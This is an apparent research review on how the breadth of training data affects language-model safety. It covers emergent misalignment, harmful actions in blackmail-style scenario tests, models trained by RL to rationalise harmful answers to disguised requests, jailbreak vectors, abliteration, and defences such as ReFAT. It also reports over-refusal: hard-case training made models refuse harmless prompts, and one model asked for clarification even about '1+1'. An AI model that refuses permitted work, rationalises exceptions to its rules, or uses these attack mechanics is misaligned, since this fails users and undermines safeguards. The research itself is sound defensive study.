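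In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The affordability model went on to favour affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers about politics and economics. The cheese conversations fitted either value, and the documents determined which one each model learned. Models trained on the documents but not the conversations showed the values less strongly.

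Without such documents, it is hard to predict what a model will infer from narrow preferences. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal American teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers differed greatly from the original model's but were usually similar to each other.

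A more practical test used scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test, though the fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations. Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively. After training on 41 million tokens of the documents, the models needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as much fine-tuning data for the same result. At the largest sizes, however, fine-tuning Qwen3 on written-out reasoning worked as well without the documents.

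This is weaker evidence against breadth than it first appears. Li, Wichers and colleagues used a diverse collection of documents, so some of the variety came from an earlier training stage instead of the demonstrations. Their specification also directly addressed fear of termination and reasoning that the ends justify the means, which are the temptations in the test.

Some evidence from outside Anthropic comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on single-turn requests for difficult advice improved results on four different kinds of test, two of which required the model to use tools. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, but the team spent weeks getting it to work, and its early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them.

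The team also found a problem with narrow data. To teach a model when to take initiative, they wrote examples in which the model asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped a lot with problems caused by a lack of variety.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

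*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow rules that their fine-tuning demonstrations leave out. The models had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. They read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The models learned those five fully. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had read unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers also removed examples of the two rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

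In a second experiment, following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples. The GLM model trained on documents about the charter then followed it in 90% of new cases where the two conflicted. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%, even though the documents contained 190 million tokens. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

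### When narrow bad data spreads

Training on narrow bad examples can make a model behave worse in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models began to express extremist views and support for AI domination. Many other kinds of data have the same effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets that researchers have reported to cause it. These belong to a larger collection that covers 19 domains, including sports and aesthetic preferences.

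Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning spreads easily from one topic to another within the same task, but less easily between tasks. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one combination at a time, using 4,100 prompts for each, and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment did spread easily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user directly what to do. In small models trained from scratch on artificial data, where the researchers controlled how similar the combinations were, changing the task again limited the spread more than changing the topic.

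Good data also worked across tasks. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any cell brought misalignment close to zero. The models had been well-behaved before the experiment, and restoring good behaviour is probably easier than building it from scratch. Still, the result fits the success of the health-only run and of the advice data.

A small dataset can spread misalignment more than a larger one. Askin and colleagues trained a Llama model on harmless answers written by a misaligned copy of itself, a method that can pass on the misalignment. About 1,200 answers to varied everyday prompts raised the average rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 57.6%, while about 7,500 answers to mathematics problems raised it only to 25.6%. The varied prompts were also much more similar to the test prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. *The Unequal Influence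 of Bad Advice* (2026) shows that individual examples also differ in their effect. Removing a fifth of the bad examples could lower the misalignment rate by 5 points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

These experiments compare one narrow dataset with another. They show that narrow data can be enough to change a model's values broadly. But none compares bad examples from one topic with the same number drawn from many topics, so they don't show how much further the change would spread with a broader dataset.

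### Selecting a character

A popular explanation for all these results is that a model learns in pretraining to simulate the many kinds of people and fictional characters in its training text, and that later training picks out and refines one of them as the assistant (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). If training on bad medical answers makes a reckless or malicious character more likely, the model will also behave badly when the subject is finance.

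Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of what this predicts about breadth. Suppose that training chooses between two characters, A and B. Each example then changes the odds:

odds of A after training = odds of A before × the product, over all examples, of p(example | A) / p(example | B)

Examples that only one of the two characters would produce change the odds a great deal, even if they are all about medicine, whereas examples that both would produce equally often have a ratio of 1 and don't change the odds, however many topics they cover. Covering more topics matters only when it rules out a character who is consistent with the narrow data, such as someone honest about medicine but dishonest about money. Medical data alone may be enough because such people are rare in the text that models learn from.

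This picture explains several of the results. Documents about affordability change the starting odds, so training on cheese preferences that fit two values can lead to either value. In the shipping experiment, the ambiguous examples all have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds at about 9 to 1 in favour of the charter. If a profit-seeker is twice as likely as a charter-follower to produce each conflicting example, four of them are enough to make profit-seeking more likely, and the researchers added 164. The two missing rules are also unsurprising, because no familiar character follows that particular set of invented shipping rules. But real training is less decisive than Bayes' rule. With 164 such examples, the formula would leave almost no chance of following the charter, yet the model still followed it 13% of the time.

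The direct evidence for characters is mixed. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5 32B that helps cause emergent misalignment. Adding this direction to a model that shared only its pretraining produced misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, but only about 2.8% of the time. In its study of beneficial traits, OpenAI looked for a common factor in the scores of 13 of its models on 33 alignment evaluations. The main factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Good behaviour in different tests is therefore somewhat connected, but the main factor leaves most of the variation unexplained.

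Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea of a general evil character. They used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the bad training data. After training, the model gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73. This figure probably overstates the relationship, because it uses averages over groups of prompts and the layer of the model that gave the best result. Harmfulness did not consistently fall with distance when the researchers instead told a model in its prompt to be evil or showed it examples of evil answers. Changing only the format of the data, from advice to code or from code to advice, also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

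That result rules out a character that takes over equally in every context. It is compatible with one that appears more strongly in some contexts than in others, as the grid of topics and tasks also suggests. Under either explanation, a developer can more safely reduce the variety of topics than the variety of formats and tasks.

### Why disguised requests are harder

A trait affects what a model tries to do once it has interpreted a request, and a disguise changes that interpretation. An honest assistant that would never forge a reference may write one as a prop for a short story, because nothing in the story looks dishonest. Better values don't help if the model doesn't recognize that they apply. This fits the earlier experiments in which safety training carried over between harm categories much better than from direct requests to disguised ones.

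Refusals also depend on boundaries that can't be worked out from character alone. Two equally kind and honest chemists could disagree about how much detail to give a stranger, and a developer has to set the limit in its policy. As with the missing shipping rules, the training data needs examples on both sides of that limit. An average gain of nine points across many evaluations is valuable to ordinary users but is weak evidence of how the model handles requests that attackers pick out. OpenAI's hostile prompts were open instructions to behave badly, so they didn't test whether the model could recognise a harmful request in disguise.

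Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show how a model can keep much of its character and still be trained to answer disguised harmful requests. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that included rules on honesty and harm. At first, the original model answered 8% of harmful requests in one disguise, and the character-trained models answered fewer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests in that disguise. Halfway through this training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of them and the original model to 82%, but by the end the rates were about the same.

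Other parts of the character survived. The same training made the original model lie more often on a test of honesty, but hardly changed how often the character-trained models lied. It did change how the character-trained models applied their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rule did not cover the request, for example because the weapon was small. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers.

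Li, Wichers and colleagues had found that explaining the values behind rules makes such excuses rarer. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases when it learned the bare rules, 12% when the specification added more detailed rules, and 2% when it added reasons. Khursheed and colleagues found that including a reason in the constitution had no such benefit after their reinforcement learning. However, the reason they included was unusual (harmful AI would damage America's lead in the field), and they trained only one model on each constitution. They also deliberately rewarded harmful answers, which a developer would not do. Their result shows that a model with a good character can still learn an exception, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

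## What varied data changes inside the model

Safety training on one kind of request can protect a model against another kind only if the model processes the two similarly. Researchers can check this in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text. A *direction* is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers, and an activation's position along it can track a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful.

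If every harmful request raises the same internal signal, training a model to act on that signal in a few cases should help in many others. But a disguise that lowers the signal could then make the training fail for every kind of harmful request.

### One signal behind many attacks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 attack styles and 352 harmful requests. To measure how each style that worked shifts the model's activations, they computed a *jailbreak vector*, which is the model's average activation on requests disguised in that style minus its average activation on the same requests in plain form.

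Different disguises caused similar shifts. In the four models easiest to attack, the average cosine similarity between vectors (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.49 and 0.66. The similarity was positive for every pair, even for a role-play script and a meaningless string of characters. Translating requests into Italian, which was not a successful attack, produced a vector much less similar to the others.

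To test whether these shifts cause the harmful answers, Ball and colleagues reversed them. They subtracted a jailbreak vector, usually from a different style, while the model processed disguised requests that had succeeded. They then removed the harmfulness direction from each vector and repeated the test. This direction is the average difference between activations on harmful requests and on harmless rewrites of them.

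| Attacks that still succeeded (%) | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same, without the harmfulness direction | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

Subtracting a jailbreak vector taken from one attack style stopped nearly all attacks in the other styles. Random vectors of the same length stopped 29% to 43% of attacks, so some attacks fail after almost any disturbance. Qwen's near-perfect result may partly reflect wider damage to the model, since the subtraction also lowered its score on a broad knowledge test by 16 points.

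Removing the harmfulness direction made the vectors much less effective in three of the four models. Weakening the signal of harm therefore seems to be a large part of what these attacks have in common, but not all of it. The vectors remained almost as similar to one another after the removal, and the attacks that lowered the signal most were not the most successful. For example, asking for the answer as a poem lowered the signal more than most styles did but succeeded on only about 30% of requests to Qwen. A single direction may also miss part of how a model represents harm, so the signal's role may be larger than the experiment shows.

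A shared signal would explain why Jiang and colleagues' model learned to refuse direct requests but still answered most disguised ones. Training would have taught the model to respond to a signal that the disguises weakened. A shared signal may not explain every failure, because Ball and colleagues left out the text encodings that Wei and colleagues had used to demonstrate mismatched generalization, and an encoded request might never raise the signal.

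### Weaknesses that models share

An attack designed for one model sometimes works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when this happens. They applied 33 attack styles to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models. They then measured how similarly the models represent harmless text. For each of 10,000 ordinary instructions, they found the 100 other instructions with the closest activations in each model, and calculated how much two models' lists overlapped.

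Whenever two models had a high overlap, the strength of an attack on one predicted its success on the other well. Models with a low overlap sometimes shared weaknesses too. The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This correlation does not show that similar representations cause shared weaknesses, because similar models often come from the same developer and may have had similar safety data.

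Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar on purpose. They trained three "student" models, each on the answers that a "teacher" model from a different family gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, so that it would keep refusing them, but none of the teacher's refusals. The overlap increased, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and attacks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

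They conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely because safety training fails to generalize. They recommend relying more on safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers. The experiment shows that two models can come to share weaknesses without sharing safety data. But it does not show that those weaknesses would survive better data, because nobody gave the teachers further safety training. Training on past-tense examples did remove one weakness from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

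The result is also harder to interpret because the transfer measure counts only attacks that work well on the student, and training the student can change which attacks those are.

### Perturbing activations instead of writing prompts

If many disguises have the same internal effect, a developer could produce that effect directly, without the disguised prompts that consistency training needs. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) developed such a method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. It uses a *refusal feature*, the same difference in activations between harmful and harmless instructions that abliteration removes. They found that four attack methods all shifted activations against this feature. When they restored the feature to its level for the undisguised requests, the attacks almost stopped working.

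ReFAT removes the refusal feature from the model's activations part of the time during otherwise ordinary refusal training, so the model has to rely on other evidence that a request is harmful. The training code recalculates the feature every four training steps because training changes it. After training, the feature is no longer removed.

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with refusal training on the same data, which consisted of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 examples from XSTest. The attack column averages their results for the four methods.

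| Model and training | Direct harmful requests answered (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4 | 16.6 | 97.2 |
| After refusal training | 4.9 | 16.5 | 96.4 |
| After ReFAT | 7.6 | 7.8 | 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 70.9 | 92.4 |
| After refusal training | 13.5 | 41.6 | 88.4 |
| After ReFAT | 5.8 | 18.4 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.7 | 34.8 | 89.2 |
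| After refusal training | 5.1 | 26.5 | 88.4 |
| After ReFAT | 5.2 | 9.2 | 88.7 |

Ordinary refusal training gave Llama no extra protection against attacks, but ReFAT halved the attacks' success rate using the same text. ReFAT did not increase over-refusal compared with ordinary training, although the test prompts came from the same benchmark as some of the training examples. On Gemma, ReFAT had no advantage against human-written jailbreak templates, which succeeded 9.9% of the time after either method.

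The method also takes little compute. It requires about 50% more forward passes through the model than ordinary fine-tuning, while an alternative that searches for new attack prompts during training requires thousands of times as many.

ReFAT still needs varied data. In some attacks that still worked, the prompt led Llama to answer in Italian or slang, far from the style of the instructions used to calculate the refusal feature. Yu and colleagues recommend calculating it from instructions that vary more in meaning and language.

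### Many perturbations instead of one

Removing a single feature tends to produce a single kind of failure, in which the model simply complies. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, trained models against many perturbations at once. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Choose 64 random directions, and add each one to the activations at an early layer while the model reads plain harmful requests.
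2. Measure the average shift that each direction causes at a later layer, and make these shifts the columns of a matrix C.
3. Adjust the directions to increase the *nuclear norm* of C, which is the sum of its singular values.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under these perturbations, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

The third step favours shifts that are both large and different from one another. Two perpendicular shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2, while two identical ones have a norm of √2, or about 1.41. The method is called "target-free" because the search has no example of a harmful answer to aim for. Even so, the directions it found led to different kinds of harmful answer, including code, role play and replies in other languages.

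The next table compares this method with ReFAT, which Chen and colleagues also ran. A judge scored answers from 0 to 100 for how harmful and useful they were, so a lower score is safer. The first column shows the average score across seven kinds of attack.

| Model and training | Average harm score | Harm score for requests hidden in code | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
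| After ReFAT | 8.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| After varied perturbations | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| After ReFAT | 7.2 | 18.7 | 29.9 |
| After varied perturbations | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| After ReFAT | 12.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| After varied perturbations | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

Varied perturbations helped most against requests hidden in code, where ReFAT did little. They also roughly doubled over-refusal in Qwen and Llama and more than tripled it in Mistral, even though the training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from the benchmark used to measure over-refusal.

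A further experiment on Qwen changed only the perturbations used in training. Training without perturbations fitted the refusal examples best but left the model most vulnerable. Training with one perturbation direction, aimed at a fixed harmful answer, helped somewhat. Training with 512 varied directions helped much more, and the 64 least similar worked about as well as all 512.

In the experiment, the other 448 directions added almost nothing, much as extra rewordings add little in the variance formula. Chen and colleagues take the experiment as causal evidence that robustness comes from covering different kinds of behaviour rather than from the number of directions. But they didn't train on 64 similar or randomly chosen directions, so they can't tell whether dissimilarity was the reason. In a separate test that varied the number of directions, the gains also levelled off beyond 64. The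 single-direction condition differed in method as well as in the number of directions.

Variety alone was not enough to produce useful perturbations. By one measure, a set of 64 random directions contained 55 independent shifts, which fell to about 42 after nine steps of adjustment. Yet only 17% of answers were harmful with the random directions, compared with 67% after the adjustment. A useful set has to make the model fail, and in different ways. Wu and colleagues' mixture of attack styles also did both.

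Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that adding fixed directions explores only activations near those the model already produces. Real attacks may change activations in more complicated ways.

### Fifteen plain requests

Some methods need hardly any variety in the attacks they train on. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the model's *attention heads*, the components that pass information between different parts of a text, and learns when to strengthen or weaken the output of each.

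This system was trained on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples at a time. The harmful examples were either all plain requests, all human-written jailbreaks, all requests with a machine-optimised string of characters, or five of each. The table averages the results for five chat models over nine kinds of harmful prompt, including plain requests. The averages for the original models come from the separate results for each model.

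| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected (%) | Ordinary requests answered (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.21 | 99.08 | 8.64 |
| Plain requests | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| Optimised strings | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
| Five of each | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

With the number of examples fixed, mixing three attack families gave almost the same protection as training on plain requests alone. Across three random seeds, the mixed training averaged 96.74%, with little variation between runs. The choice of the 15 harmful examples may have mattered more. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model rejected 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests, but only 72.8% after training on the mixture, which included jailbreaks of that kind.

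These models already refused most plain harmful requests, and they were trained on refusals based on their own. The training therefore had to strengthen an existing response, which should be easier if different attacks weaken the same signal. A model that has not yet learned what to refuse would probably need more than this.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed set of 30 examples raised the rejection rate to 96.1%, but the models then answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests. The success of AttentionSwitch with 15 plain examples therefore does not justify fine-tuning on such a small set.

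Rejection rates also fell when attackers could adapt to the defence. Obidov and colleagues adapted two attack methods to target the models they had trained on plain requests. These models rejected an average of 85% of the adapted attacks, compared with about 95% of the unadapted ones. The original models rejected 59%.

### The opening words of a refusal

Developers can vary the refusals in their data as well as the requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead repeated one refusal throughout their past-tense data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied how this kind of repetition affects OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters.

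The study uses *stable rank*, which measures how evenly a set of changes is spread over different directions. It equals the sum of the squared singular values of a matrix divided by the largest of them:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + ...) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 if all the changes lie along one line and 4 if they are spread equally over four perpendicular directions.

For the first words of a set of refusals, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word. If 80 of 100 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1/0.8 = 1.25, however many different words open the other 20. If four words each open 25 refusals, it is 1/0.25 = 4. A few unusual refusals therefore make little difference if most still begin the same way.

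Training on a refusal changes the model's activations so that the refusal's first word becomes more likely. If refusals always start with the same word, these changes tend to point in the same direction. In the released OLMo model, the activation shifts associated with refusing 60 harmful prompts had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. This concentration makes a model more vulnerable to abliteration.

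Labunets first compared nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, selected so that the refusals to each set began with between 1 and 16 different words. Sets with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing one direction had less effect on them. But the sets contained different prompts, so their topics could also have differed.

In a second experiment, Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 refusal openings in equal proportions. The openings were the only planned difference in the data. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions, though they needed different amounts of training to get there. More varied openings again led to a higher stable rank and made the refusals harder to remove.

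Varying the first words of refusals takes almost no effort and needs no new situations. However, the experiment used a small model, harmless questions and one method of removing refusals. It did not test disguised prompts, so it does not show that this protects a model against ordinary jailbreaks. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence even against direct changes to a model's activations.

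### What the interventions establish

Subtracting jailbreak vectors and restoring the refusal feature are interventions, so they show that a shared shift in activations helps cause harmful answers in the models tested. The comparison of ReFAT with refusal training also supports a causal conclusion, because both used the same examples. The chemistry experiment shows that varied openings have a causal effect, at least for one small model. The distillation experiment shows that training on another model's harmless answers can make attacks transfer better, but greater similarity between the models may not be the only reason.

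The similarity between jailbreak vectors, the link between representations and shared weaknesses across the 20 open models, and the first comparison of refusal openings are all only correlational.

None of these studies varied the breadth of a text dataset and then measured the signal of harm, so it is still a hypothesis that broad data works by making that signal harder to suppress. To test it, researchers could train copies of one model on datasets of equal size, some covering many situations and others few. They could then measure how much new disguises lower the signal in each copy. If restoring the signal to the same level in every copy removed the difference in attack success, the signal would explain the benefit of breadth.

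## Choosing and ordering the examples

Developers often have far more candidate examples than they need. They can choose at random, take the prompts that the model handles worst, or cover as many kinds of case as possible. They can also decide which examples to train on first. Small sets achieve most of the safety of large ones, but random choice is competitive with more sophisticated methods, and training on only hard cases makes a model refuse far too often.

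### A thousand examples out of half a million

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 40,961, so more than nine in ten requests closely repeated another. A reasoning model then answered each remaining request with a safety policy in its prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three.

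To cut the set to 1,000 examples without losing breadth, they removed examples from its most crowded parts. If an example's source made up a share p_s of the set and its harm category a share p_c, and both shares were at least average, its chance of removal was p_s × p_c. They repeatedly deleted the example with the highest chance and recalculated. Training an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on the final set raised its average share of safe answers from 55.7% to 94.6%.

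*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in some reasoning models, an internal signal of refusal stays high while the model thinks about a harmful request, then drops sharply just before the answer. The researchers scored 40,000 WildJailbreak examples by the size of this drop and kept the 700 with the largest. Before training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 19% of the time against one model and 38% against another. Training on the 700 examples lowered both rates to 6%, while training on all 40,000 lowered them to 2% and 1%. The paper calls these results comparable, and the small set did achieve most of the improvement, but attacks succeeded three to six times as often as after training on the full set.

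The comparison has no random set of 700, so it doesn't show that the scoring was necessary. Random choice can work well. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a safety classifier trained on 500 random examples for 50 passes came within 3% of one trained on the full dataset. A classifier's task is easier than a chat model's, but Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to make a reasoning model refuse most harmful requests. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a small set was well chosen.

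### Scoring prompts by how often the model fails

A more direct way to choose examples is to find the prompts that the model gets wrong. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, did this for two Llama 3 chat models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters:

1. Take 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and have the model answer each one 64 times.
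2. Have three judge models label every answer, and count it as harmful if at least two agree.
3. Divide the number of harmful answers by 64 to get the prompt's difficulty score.
4. Drop the prompts that never produced a harmful answer and the few that never produced a safe one. This left 2,388 prompts for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller.
5. Pair each remaining prompt with one of the model's own safe answers, chosen at random, and sort the prompts from hardest to easiest.

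The large number of answers matters because most failures are rare. A prompt that fails 5% of the time would show no failures in 81% of tests with four answers, but in only 4% of tests with 64. "Hard" is relative, and for the larger model the cut-off for the hardest half was a failure rate of about 9%, or six answers in 64.

Three of the five training sets were the hardest half of these prompts, a random half, and an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts as a control. The fourth alternated the hardest half with benign look-alikes, and the fifth did the same with the random half.

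| Training set | 8B: attacks that succeeded (%) | 8B: disguised harmless refused (%) | 8B: plain harmless refused (%) | 3B: attacks that succeeded (%) | 3B: disguised harmless refused (%) | 3B: plain harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
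| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Without look-alikes, training on the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half made almost no difference, because both nearly eliminated successful attacks by making the models refuse almost everything that looked like an attack. With look-alikes, attacks succeeded about three percentage points less often after training on the hardest half than on the random half, but the models also refused 14 to 19 percentage points more of the disguised harmless prompts. Hard examples seem to have made the models more cautious without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

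Both halves came from prompts that the model had already failed at least once, so the experiment doesn't compare difficult prompts with a random sample of all 5,000. The halves also differed in order, because the models saw the hardest prompts in descending order of difficulty and the random half in random order. Gupta and colleagues trained each version only once. Training the smaller model on its own answers to ordinary prompts cut attack success from 20.1% to 11.8%, a much bigger change than the one they attribute to difficulty.

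### What benign look-alikes add

Gupta and colleagues had the model write the answers for their look-alikes. They took disguised but harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and had the model answer each one four times. If at least one answer wasn't a refusal, they kept the prompt and used that answer as the training target. The larger model refused about one time in six, so they kept more than 90% of the prompts.

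The harmful examples were identical with and without the look-alikes, so the added data must explain the change. For the larger model, adding look-alikes cut refusals of disguised harmless prompts from 84% to 49% with the hardest half and from 79% to 30% with the random half. It also raised attack success on WildJailbreak by three to five percentage points. On another benchmark, WildGuardMix, attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time before training, 2.9% after training on the hardest half with look-alikes, and 4.4% after training on the random half with look-alikes, so most or all of the safety gain on that test was gone. Gupta and colleagues write that attack rates on all three safety benchmarks stayed well below the original rates, but this is wrong for WildGuardMix.

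No run alternated ordinary harmless prompts with the harmful ones, so we don't know whether they would have worked as well as the look-alikes. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) compared the two kinds of harmless prompt in models that pass text through the same layers several times. Adding 700 look-alikes and adding 700 ordinary prompts led to similar rates of refusing harmless requests. This may be because both additions gave the data the same ratio of refusals to other answers.

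Jiang and colleagues, however, included 300,000 ordinary instructions in every training set, and a model trained on harmful disguised requests still refused many harmless disguised requests. Ordinary data may prevent a general reluctance to answer, but recipes and homework questions can't teach a model that some role play is fine.

### Covering directions inside the model

Each prompt gets its own difficulty score, so choosing the hardest prompts can select two that are nearly identical. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, instead chose prompts that differ from one another in a model's activations. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activations at each prompt's last token in a middle layer of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which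 these activations vary most. The first 25 directions captured 73% of the variance, so 25 numbers describe each prompt's activations reasonably well.

The selection method, farthest-point sampling, adds one prompt at a time. If z_i is the list of 25 numbers for prompt i, the next prompt is the one that maximises

min over chosen prompts j of ‖z_i − z_j‖

A prompt's score is its distance to the closest prompt already in the set. A prompt close to any of the chosen ones scores badly, even if its wording is completely different. Prompts from different papers often lay close together, so the model encounters less variety than a list of 32 attack families suggests.

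Kang and colleagues compared this method with random choice, adding 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts to a fixed set of ordinary instructions. The table shows how many of about 2,000 harmful prompts the trained model explicitly refused in each of two tests. The second test combines techniques from many attacks.

| Jailbreak prompts in training | WildJailbreak, chosen for coverage | WildJailbreak, random | Combined techniques, chosen for coverage | Combined techniques, random |
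|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Choosing prompts for coverage beat choosing them at random at every budget, but a few more random prompts would have made up the difference. On WildJailbreak, 70 prompts chosen for coverage did as well as 80 random ones, and 80 did as well as 90. On the other test, ten more random prompts added between 110 and 194 refusals, whereas choosing for coverage added at most 35, about as many as three more random prompts would add. That gain could justify the effort if an expert has to write and check each answer, but hardly if a model generates them.

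The counts have no error bars, so a different random draw might close some of these gaps, and they don't cover over-refusal. Kang and colleagues conclude that covering the model's own directions is better than covering textual variety, but they compared their method only with random choice. The natural comparison would have been a set that spread prompts evenly over the 32 attack families. Li, Yu and colleagues, who selected examples by internal features, provide better evidence for this general approach because they also measured over-refusal.

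### Different failures on the same prompt

Developers can also vary the bad answers in their data. A safety-trained model may comply with a harmful request only once in 100 tries, and its rare harmful answers may take several forms. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a method for finding these answers. For each harmful prompt, the method begins 1,024 answers and stops each after 64 tokens. It keeps 256 that are both probable and different from one another, extends those by another 64 tokens, then keeps 64 and completes them. Most of the discarded beginnings are repetitive refusals.

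They used the harmful answers as negative examples in reinforcement learning, with the model's own refusals as positive ones. For comparison, they also collected negative examples from 64 randomly sampled answers per prompt and from *diverse beam search*, which builds likely answers word by word with a penalty for similarity. An attack counted as successful if any of 64 new random answers was harmful. The success rate fell from 75% before training to 36% with random sampling, 41% with beam search and 24% with the new method.

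These rates are for 64 tries, so the risk per answer is much smaller. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a 75% success rate would mean a 2.1% chance of harm in each answer, and 24% would mean 0.4%.

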